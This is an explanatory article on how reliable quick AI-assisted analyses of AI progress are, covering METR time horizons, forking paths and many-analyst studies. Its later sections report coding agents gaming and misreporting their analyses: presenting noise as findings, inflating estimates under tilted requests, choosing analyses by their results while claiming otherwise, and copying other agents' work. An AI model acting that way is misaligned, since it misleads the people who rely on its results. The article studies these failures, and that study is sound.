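# Reliability of quick AI-assisted data analyses in debates about AI progress and risk

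## What a quick AI-assisted analysis is, and the charts it usually starts from

A quick AI-assisted analysis is an empirical analysis that someone makes in minutes to days and shares before outside review. A language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) does much of the data gathering, coding, curve fitting or plotting. The usual tool is a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. People who debate the speed and danger of AI progress now often post these analyses on forums and in newsletters.

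One quick AI-assisted analysis appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just published a graph of progress at Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the user dprkay (2026) had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, through Claude Code, redraw the graph several ways: without trend lines, with public models only, and with a later starting point for the speed-up. dprkay discloses the AI use in the first sentence and ends with a list of doubts, including that the whole pattern might be noise.

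A report from an institute or a laboratory can contain much the same graph as a quick analysis, but differs in the work done before publication. To measure one model, METR's staff launch six runs of every task, about a thousand in all, look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and have several people review the suspicious ones. This takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of capability, prepared the data in four different ways, and ranked the curves by how well they predicted later data. A coding agent could do most of Epoch AI's analysis in an afternoon, but someone has to think to ask for it.

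A peer-reviewed paper also has to satisfy referees the author did not choose. Academic work on these charts is recent. In an October preprint, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible statistical model and tested whether the new estimates predicted results better.

In a forecast by judgement, a person openly adjusts the result of extending a trend line. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the length of the software tasks that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised that to 24 because the trend might have sped up, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours. By March a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities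 (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the guess to over 100 hours. Readers can dispute these adjustments because Cotra wrote them down. In a quick analysis, the coding agent may make an equally large adjustment, such as dropping a model from the data, without the person who posts the graph noticing.

### Time horizon and doubling time

Cotra was forecasting the time horizon, METR's best-known measure. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR estimates that a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. METR times paid, skilled professionals on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For some tasks, METR has to estimate the human time. Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity that a program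 can grade. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If it is $d$ months, the quantity grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. Seven months gives $2^{1.71}$, about 3.3x a year, and 3.6 months gives $2^{3.33}$, about 10x. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, which is why modest-looking changes in it turn into dramatic headlines. Rounding also affects the result. METR gives its long-run figure as both 196 days and 7 months, but 196 days works out to about 3.6x a year instead of 3.3x.

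In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with a larger one of 228 and published doubling times for both. Adding the yearly factors to METR's figures gives this:

| Models included in the fit | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (3.6x a year) | 196 days (3.6x), with old values for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days (4.6x) | 131 days (6.9x) |
| From 2024 | 109 days (10x) | 89 days (17x) |

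The numbers in the table range from 3.6x to 17x, and all are METR's own figures or simple arithmetic on them. The models are mostly the same in both columns. Older models scored lower on the new tasks and recent models scored higher. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### METR's November 2026 update

The current figures date from 20 November 2026, when METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report from the news site The Information, says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra gave in January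 for the end of the year, though METR has changed the tasks since then.

According to the rest of the update's title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that METR had been running out of hard tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By May, METR was marking every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The November set adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones where success can't be checked automatically.

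Progress on open-ended work is less clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff judged none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The same summary describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, which is hard to reconcile with none of the evaluations being useful. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

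Both news stories also wrongly give four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. METR's own figure for that chart was around seven months. Four months is close to the doubling time for models since 2023 when measured on the January 2026 tasks. A coding agent that took its numbers from news coverage would use the wrong doubling time, and the resulting graph would still look normal.

### ECI and AECI

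Time horizons depend on one family of tasks. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score that analysts can use to compare models over time. ECI points have no everyday unit. On a mathematics index that Epoch AI scaled to be comparable with ECI, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. People mostly look at the slope of an ECI chart, in points per year. A straight line in ECI corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizon, so "acceleration" on this scale means a line that bends upwards or breaks into a steeper one.

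AECI, which dprkay's graphs showed, is Anthropic's internal version of the index. By dprkay's calculation, a gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points between two models amounts to about three weeks of progress at a slope of 29 points a year. AECI became widely known through METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from it most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can redraw the published points but have little to check them against.

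### How an analysis gets made, and where errors enter

Suppose someone asks a coding agent whether AI progress sped up in 2026. To answer with data, someone first has to pick a measure of progress, and it may not capture what the asker meant, which researchers call a failure of construct validity. The wording of the request can also bias the result, as when the asker tells the agent to "show that progress is accelerating" instead of asking whether it is.

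Next the agent collects data. It may copy an outdated figure, misread a value from an image, or make one up. Without provenance (a record of where each number came from and what the agent did to it), nobody can tell which of these happened. METR cautions readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no time horizon yet. A request for a full table may make the agent more likely to invent the missing values.

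Cleaning means putting the collected numbers into one consistent table, and the danger is combining numbers that aren't comparable. On its old tasks, METR put the November 2023 version of GPT-4 at 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 138, a 16-fold rise. On its new tasks, it put them at 3.6 and 214 minutes, a 59-fold rise. An agent that takes one model's number from the old tasks and the other's from the new ones gets a 25-fold or 38-fold rise, depending on which it takes from each, and neither figure is meaningful because it compares results from different tasks.

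The next step is to choose a statistical model, including a curve, a starting date and a way of measuring error. The agent makes any of these choices that the person doesn't. Readers of the finished post see one of many reasonable combinations.

The graph can mislead even when the fit is sound, for example by leaving out the uncertainty. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. A single dot at 320 doesn't show that the top of the interval is more than four times the bottom.

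Somebody then writes a headline that turns a result about software tasks into a claim about work in general. For example, an eight-hour horizon becomes "AI can do a day's work". METR expressly denies this, because its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and the professionals it timed had little context for them.

Sharing a chart as a screenshot causes further harm because it leaves out the code and the caveats. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people have posted screenshots of the chart "to death" on X. Corrections don't spread as well. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure that had affected its measurements and updated its page, but screenshots from February still show the old results.

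### Why small differences matter

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from what they might imply about takeoff, the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, especially because AI does AI research. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, roughly a working year, requires 5.6 doublings. That would take a little over three years if doublings take seven months each, or about twenty months if they take 3.6. METR's paper introducing the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported a similar sensitivity. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data moved the predicted arrival of month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

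Forecasters do change their forecasts in response to differences of this size. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before.

Arguments about research speed magnify small differences further. METR assessed that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster its researchers must then be working. Training compute, the other main input, had not sped up in the same way, so algorithms must have improved roughly two to three times as fast as before. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that,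 so a range of two to three becomes four to nine even before any extrapolation. Cotra then allowed for ideas getting harder to find and estimated that labour had sped up about 10 times, stressing that the figure is very uncertain.

Published forecasts shifted within days. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought 2027 likely. They said at the top that they were publishing quickly and that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions.

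Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the same assessment as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. That acceleration depends on whether AI improving AI can keep speeding itself up without more computing power, and a faster trend on a chart is only indirect evidence about that.

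### What quick analyses are good for

Because so much rests on a few charts, it is useful that outsiders can test them. METR publishes its analysis code and data, but it has limited staff and skips some models. With a coding agent, one person can spend a weekend testing a variation that METR hasn't tried and post the result while people are still arguing. Peer review would often give a better answer, but only after people had already updated their views.

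The best of this work is careful and useful. In late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined a weakness in the method behind METR's influential chart. The method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. AI wrote practically all the code for the analysis. ErnestScribbler shared that code and named one possible bias that only METR's unpublished data could test.

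Outsiders also bring data that the original chart left out. The day after METR's November update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI with figures OpenAI and Google had released on AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. The comparison may have problems (Naam's post answers several critics), but it quantified a gap that people had mostly argued about without numbers.

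ErnestScribbler's post opens with an unusually exact account of how AI was used. AI did the coding, the person and the AI came up with the analysis ideas together, and the person wrote the text. The openings of the pieces by Naam, Greenblatt, and Lifland and colleagues, and of Cotra's November post, do not mention AI use. This omission is common and does not show whether AI was used. The errors do not show it either, since people made all of them long before coding agents existed. Each real case therefore needs a label saying whether its author disclosed AI use. An undisclosed case can still show how a type of error works, but it cannot show that AI caused the error or how often AI causes such errors.

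## Many defensible analyses of the same data

Two people can get different growth rates from the same list of AI models and scores without either making a mistake. One might fit a trend to every model since 2019 to use all the data, while the other starts in 2023, because earlier models could barely do the tasks, and keeps only the best model at each date. A specification is one complete set of such choices: the data included, the variables, the statistical model and the measure of error. Statisticians call the many reasonable specifications an analyst could have chosen "forking paths", after a 2013 paper by Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

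Gelman and Loken were worried about p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarises Gelman and Loken's argument that a p-value can be invalid even when the analyst ran only one test, if they chose that test after looking at the data. Suppose someone notices that scores turn upwards in October 2025, starts a second trend line there, and runs a single test of whether it is steeper than the first. If the scores had turned upwards in June, they would have started the second line in June, so chance had many opportunities to produce a "significant" break.

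P-hacking goes further, because the analyst actually tries one specification after another until one gives a wanted or significant result, then reports that one. With a coding agent, it can be hard to tell the two apart, because the agent can try a dozen fits in a minute and describe only the last.

Sampling error is a separate problem that comes from having one set of data when another was possible. METR, for example, could have picked a different 228 tasks. An ordinary confidence interval covers sampling error but not forking paths, so it usually understates how wrong the number might be. Plain mistakes, such as giving a model the wrong release date, are also separate, because nobody would defend them once they were pointed out. An analyst can fix every mistake and still have many specifications to choose from.

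### How far selection can move a result

The teaching slides *P-hacking, Spurious Significance, and the Bayesian Diagnosis* work through an imaginary trial of a teaching method that does nothing, with 30 students. The researcher has to decide which outliers to drop, which other variables to adjust for, which students to include, whether to use a one-tailed or two-tailed test, and when to measure the outcome. If each decision has two options, there are $2^5 = 32$ specifications. Each has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is

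$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81.$$

A researcher who reports only the best-looking result therefore has about an 81% chance of something to report, although there is nothing to find.

The 81% is too high for this example because the formula assumes 32 independent tests, and all 32 specifications use the same 30 students. If the treated students happened to be the stronger ones, most of the specifications will show an effect. False positives therefore tend to occur together, which makes it more likely that there are none at all than if the tests were independent. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 50%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 17%, still more than three times the nominal 5%.

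Arguments about AI progress are more often about the size of a number than about whether it is significant. Suppose ten independent specifications estimate how much progress has sped up, and the estimates centre on 1.5x with a standard deviation of 0.25. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre:

$$1.5 + 1.54 \times 0.25 \approx 1.9.$$

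The smallest of the ten estimates averages about 1.1x. So from the same ten analyses, one person can honestly produce a graph in which progress has nearly doubled, and another can produce one in which it has hardly changed. Trying a hundred specifications raises the expected maximum only to about 2.1x. Correlation between specifications also lowers the maximum. If it is 0.5, the largest of ten averages about 1.8x.

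### Claude Code and the leisure data

In his post *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a simulated dataset of 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. The five demographic and six behavioural variables were all random noise. Within minutes, Claude reported that more educated people took part in fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019) and graphed the relationship.

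Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons Claude had made. Claude then applied the standard Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. With about 25 tests, the corrected p-value was 0.475, and Claude withdrew the finding. In a new session on the same data, Claude found that women took part in twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001) and that the relationship between screen time and exercise reverses with age. It also offered advice for public health messaging.

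The second session is more worrying because its finding would have survived the correction that eliminated the first one (0.0001 × 25 = 0.0025). The sessions are also hard to reconcile. According to its output, the first session ran all pairwise correlations and group comparisons and reported the strongest significant result, but a complete search should have found the difference between men and women. Either it skipped some comparisons or it used a different test. The count of 25 also looks doubtful, since eleven variables make 55 pairs before anyone divides people by age or occupation. A correction for multiple tests depends on knowing how many were run, and here the only count came from the agent that ran them.

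This trial shows that a follow-up question can make an agent withdraw a result it has just stated confidently, and that starting again can produce a new one. The trial was informal and had only two sessions, so it can't show how often Claude Code does this.

### When human teams analyse the same data

Pure noise is an extreme case. Researchers have also measured how much analysts disagree about real data by giving many teams the same dataset and question.

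In the best-known of these many-analyst studies (Silberzahn et al., 2018), 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly fewer red cards) to 2.93 (nearly triple the odds). In a later study (Breznau et al., 2022), 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The organisers tried to explain the spread using a coded list of the teams' decisions, but 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

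Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 finance teams test six hypotheses about market quality on the same data. The spread between teams' estimates, which they called the "nonstandard error", was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a typical team's own analysis. One team's confidence interval therefore covers only part of the uncertainty.

Such studies are rare because they are so expensive. Menkveld's project involved 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work.

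### When AI agents do it

Coding agents have made the experiment easier to run. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets: the soccer data, a long-running survey of American voters, and METR's trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, which people often cite in arguments about AI progress. The analysts used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made the remaining choices itself.

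The analysts' conclusions still varied widely. On the voter survey, some valid analyses gave positive effects and others negative ones. The analysts differed in how many variables they adjusted for, which kind of regression they used, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled survey years.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, which they call personas. The most sceptical persona described the hypothesis as implausible, and the most confirmation-seeking one openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these two by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and by 66 on METR's trial. These gaps remained after an AI auditor rejected about a third of all runs as flawed. Changing the model also shifted the results, so two people may post opposite conclusions from the same data simply because one used Claude and the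 other used Qwen.

In another test, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the written specification from one of the human teams that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result, so for that analysis, writing the choices down had removed most of the room for disagreement.

In Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, there is a closer look at where the spread comes from. They repeated Menkveld's design with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how trading in a large American stock fund changed between 2015 and 2024. The whole experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The width of the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.43 to 10.69 percentage points a year, depending on the hypothesis. For some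 hypotheses, one choice accounted for most of it:

| What the agents measured | Width of the middle half of estimates (points a year) | Most influential choice | Width among agents who chose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Count dollars or shares | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 0.43 | Use logarithms or raw values | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| How far trades move the price | 10.34 | Type of measure | 1.35 to 2.59, leaving out one group of six agents |
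| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Type of measure, and whether to keep its sign | 1.45 to 2.73 |

Trading volume is the clearest case, because nearly all of the spread came from whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. Both are reasonable measures, but dollar volume rises with the share price even if people trade the same number of shares. Agents that chose the same measure hardly disagreed. No single choice explains much of the spread in the market efficiency results. But among agents that used one common measure of efficiency, keeping or dropping its sign changed the median from a decline of 0.6% a year to a rise of 1.6%.

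Gao and Xiao then tried to get the agents to agree. First, AI reviewers wrote comments on every report and the agents revised their work. The spread hardly changed. That makes sense if most of the choices were defensible to begin with, since a reviewer has no grounds for telling an agent that dollars are wrong and shares are right. Next the agents read the five top-rated reports and revised again. This time the spread collapsed, largely because agents copied what the top reports had done. (In trial runs where Gao and Xiao had not isolated the agents from one another, some found other agents' outputs and copied those.)

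Agreement between AI analyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because Opus and Sonnet each had stable preferences for particular measures, and all the agents together explored a narrower range of methods than the human teams did. If someone asks Claude the same question five times and gets similar answers, they have mostly learned what Claude tends to do. An agent that has just read METR's methods page may well reproduce METR's specification, in which case a matching result would add very little to METR's own.

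### Reporting the whole spread

The usual remedy is multiverse analysis, which means running all or many of the defensible specifications and reporting the spread of results. If the estimated speed-up stays between 1.6x and 1.8x under every reasonable choice, disagreement about those choices hardly matters. If it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, readers can look for the choices that cause the spread and argue about those.

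After the trial with 150 agents, Gao and Xiao built a system that runs many defensible analyses of a published paper's data. One agent lists the choices involved in the paper's analysis. A second judges which options are valid before anyone has seen a result, so that it can't favour options with convenient answers. A third runs every valid combination, and a fourth checks the work. In tests on ten papers from a leading management journal, the effect mostly kept its published direction but often lost statistical significance. For two of the papers, no valid specification gave a significant effect in the published direction. Five papers contained claims of robustness that their own data did not support. The system cost tens of dollars per paper, so expense is now a weak reason for reporting only one specification.

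A multiverse analysis is only as good as the list of choices someone draws up for it. In three of the ten papers, the second agent ruled out the option that the paper's headline result had used. The researchers who wrote those papers would presumably disagree, and their lists would have produced a different multiverse. Counting specifications can also mislead. If 80 of 100 specifications show acceleration, the probability of acceleration is not 80%, because adding 50 near-copies of one specification would change the share without adding any evidence.

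Lists of decisions can also be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran's AI analyses fell outside the fixed list of categories prepared for them, and that in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. Their own tool, ForkSCOPE, instead builds its list from the analysts' code. It extracts each decision and groups decisions that answer the same question, with a person settling the doubtful cases. It also compares the code with the written report and marks "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the report.

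Quick analyses of AI progress probably contain many unreported decisions. For example, an agent can average two scores for the same model, or keep only the first version of each model, with one line of code.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most consequential recent example is METR's November 2026 assessment of progress at Anthropic, which led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. Although the work was AI-assisted, it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. METR discloses that Anthropic supplied free model usage, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

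METR's main measurement was the slope of AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also published the results of alternative analysis choices, which ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. That range is wider than the confidence interval, as Menkveld's work would lead one to expect. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and that a true figure near 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls the range from 1.3x to 3x a confidence interval, but it is a judgement based partly on evidence Anthropic redacted.

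People who repeat the result give different baselines. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz say that METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), gives the baseline as "a year earlier", and Cotra gives it as the previous twelve months. A coding agent asked to check the doubling would use a different baseline depending on which account it followed, and could get a different ratio.

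METR's estimate also depends on which companies are included, falling to 1.4x with models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

### The same graph, redrawn

The AECI graphs that dprkay had Claude Code redraw differ in which models they include and how their trend lines can change. Anthropic's Sonnet models are mid-sized, its Opus models are larger, and Mythos, which arrived in 2026, is larger still.

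The most important choice is whether to allow a jump in the fitted line. METR fitted a line that becomes steeper in October 2025. dprkay suspected that Mythos had also brought a large one-off gain, and fitted a line that jumps at Mythos and then continues at a new slope. As a hypothetical example, if scores had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 28 the following year, a single steeper line would give a speedup of 28/15, or about 1.9x. If 4 of those 28 points came all at once from building a bigger model, only 24 would belong to the ongoing trend, and the speedup would be 1.6x. The two fits describe the past year about equally well but predict different rates of progress for the next one.

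| Version | What it assumes | Slope after the change |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | Progress sped up in October 2025, with no separate jump | 1.9x the earlier slope |
| dprkay, without Sonnet models | Larger models show the underlying trend; Mythos brought a one-off jump and a faster trend | 1.63x |
| dprkay, with a ten-week delay | As above, but the faster trend starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos | 1.69x |
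| dprkay, without Mythos models | Opus models, plus two early Sonnets, show the trend on their own | 34.8 points a year |

The delay allows for the time researchers need to learn to use a new model and the time it takes to train the models they build with its help. Starting the steeper line later leaves less time to reach the same scores, so its slope has to increase. dprkay thought that improvements to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, might take three to six months to show up, so the ten-week delay is a guess. dprkay also pointed out that the version without a delay makes sense only if the acceleration began with an earlier model, Opus 4.5.

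The trend without Mythos looks the fastest, at 34.8 points a year, but it can't continue for long. dprkay put the Mythos trend at 27 to 29 points a year, so Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. A more natural reading is that Opus is catching up because Anthropic can now train it on the outputs of Mythos. Someone who posted only this graph would show a dramatic acceleration that is a poor basis for a forecast.

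dprkay also drew a version with public models only. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could support a story in which Mythos was a single step and the pace never changed, and that the unreleased models rule this story out. Adding recent internal models also moved the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Here the choice of data decides between two different accounts of what happened.

Any one of these graphs could easily have misled readers if posted alone. Someone could have cited the 1.63x as evidence that METR exaggerated, or the line without Mythos as evidence that things are even worse than METR thinks. Together, the graphs let readers trace each change in the number to an assumption and decide how plausible that assumption is. For example, a reader has reason to go below 1.9x if they think Mythos was a one-off, and to stay near it if they doubt that. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis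 of METR's time horizons is useful for the same reason, since it reports how far the doubling time moved in every variation.

The set of analyses is still small. dprkay gives slopes for only some of the versions and does not link to any code, so nobody can check for unreported decisions. The 1.63x and 1.69x also come from almost the same data points, so their closeness is little evidence that either is right. Both fall inside METR's confidence interval. Together with METR's own alternatives, they suggest that Anthropic fairly likely sped up, but whether the pace has doubled is still quite uncertain.

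Redrawing the trend also can't establish what caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons are redacted. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation. (The opening of the comment does not mention AI use.) On Epoch AI's public index, the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models about doubled in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's pace rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company's trend is roughly straight before and after its one break, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later. That would also help explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes every developer, since OpenAI's faster pace would already be in the baseline.

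If Anthropic had a late but ordinary gain from reasoning training, its line should stay straight at the new slope, as OpenAI's did. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the line should keep getting steeper. A year of scores is too little data to tell the two explanations apart, and plotting the same scores differently doesn't change that.

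## Instructions that tilt the result

Directional framing means wording a request so that it reveals which answer the person wants. "Show that AI progress is accelerating" is directional, while "test whether AI progress is accelerating" is mostly neutral. Researchers usually call it sycophancy when a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to want. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition and also covers behaviour such as excessive praise. For data analysis, it is enough to define sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user's wishes when the data and the question stay the same.

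The wish can affect an analysis in three places. It can affect the choice of specification, for example if an agent starts its trend line in 2023 instead of 2019 because the later start gives a steeper slope. It can affect reporting, for example if the agent fits six curves and mentions only the steepest. It can also affect the verdict, for example if the agent reports the same numbers as a neutral analyst would but calls a weak result clear evidence. Rerunning the code would not reveal this last problem.

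### What agents refuse and what they accept

Few people openly tell an agent to p-hack, but many would like a significant result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave the two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. They wrote eight versions of the request, combining two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result. They ran each version ten times for each study and agent, for a total of 640 sessions.

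According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates were stable under neutral requests and under explicit requests for significant results, which the agents refused as scientific misconduct. When a request presented searching through different specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents did so systematically and returned inflated estimates. The inflation was larger for studies whose design left more choices open.

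Plain pressure had very little effect in these four studies, which is reassuring because it is probably the most common kind. The request that did tilt the results is harder to guard against because it closely resembles a request for a multiverse analysis. The two differ in whether the person reports the whole range of results or only the top of it, and the agent may not be able to tell which they intend.

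The experiment dates from February 2026, and newer agents have done worse on a looser task. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four agents for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the worst of the four 98%. An analyst who had fixed one test in advance would report one 5% of the time. These figures show that the problem seen in Kucharski's two sessions with Claude Code happens often.

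The request in this experiment shows that the person wants a finding, but it doesn't favour any particular answer. A likely reason the results differ from Asher's is that the published studies came with a question, whereas here the agents could pick whichever question gave the best-looking answer.

Gunsilius and colleagues also measured how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They reset the agent, run it again on random subsamples of the data, and record how often it picks the same analysis. They then compare its overall rate with its rate on subsamples where that analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the one it first reported. The ratio is the selection multiplier:

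$$\lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{agent picks the analysis} \mid \text{result looks this good})}{\Pr(\text{agent picks the analysis})}.$$

If the agent ignores the results when choosing an analysis, $\lambda$ is 1. If there is no real effect, Bayes' rule implies that the chance of a p-value of $p$ or less, given that the agent picked this analysis, is $\lambda p$ instead of $p$. If $\lambda$ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

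On data from a well-known economics paper, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same specification throughout. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it didn't search for a particular result is therefore weak evidence.

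### The same estimates with a different verdict

Correcting a p-value doesn't help if the written conclusion ignores it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined estimates and conclusions separately. They gave Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, on which 73 human teams had disagreed. Each agent completed 20 independent runs per version of the request, and every run produced a plan, code, a table of estimates and a written conclusion.

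Under a neutral request, the agents used a wide variety of methods. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. No agent's model matched any of the sampled human models on all 174 recorded decisions. The agents chose from a narrower range of country samples than the humans did, however, so how varied their analyses are seems to depend on what one counts. Their estimates were mostly similar to the human ones, and most were indistinguishable from zero.

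Alizadeh and colleagues then tried two kinds of directional request. In one, they told the agent that it was a researcher who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and favoured tougher immigration laws. This changed which methods the agents used, but the average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views had leaned slightly further in the expected direction, averaging −0.013 against −0.001 for neutral teams.

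The other request was much blunter. It told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Agent and request | Estimates significantly favouring the hypothesis | Runs concluding that the data support it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
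| Codex, told to select supporting results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

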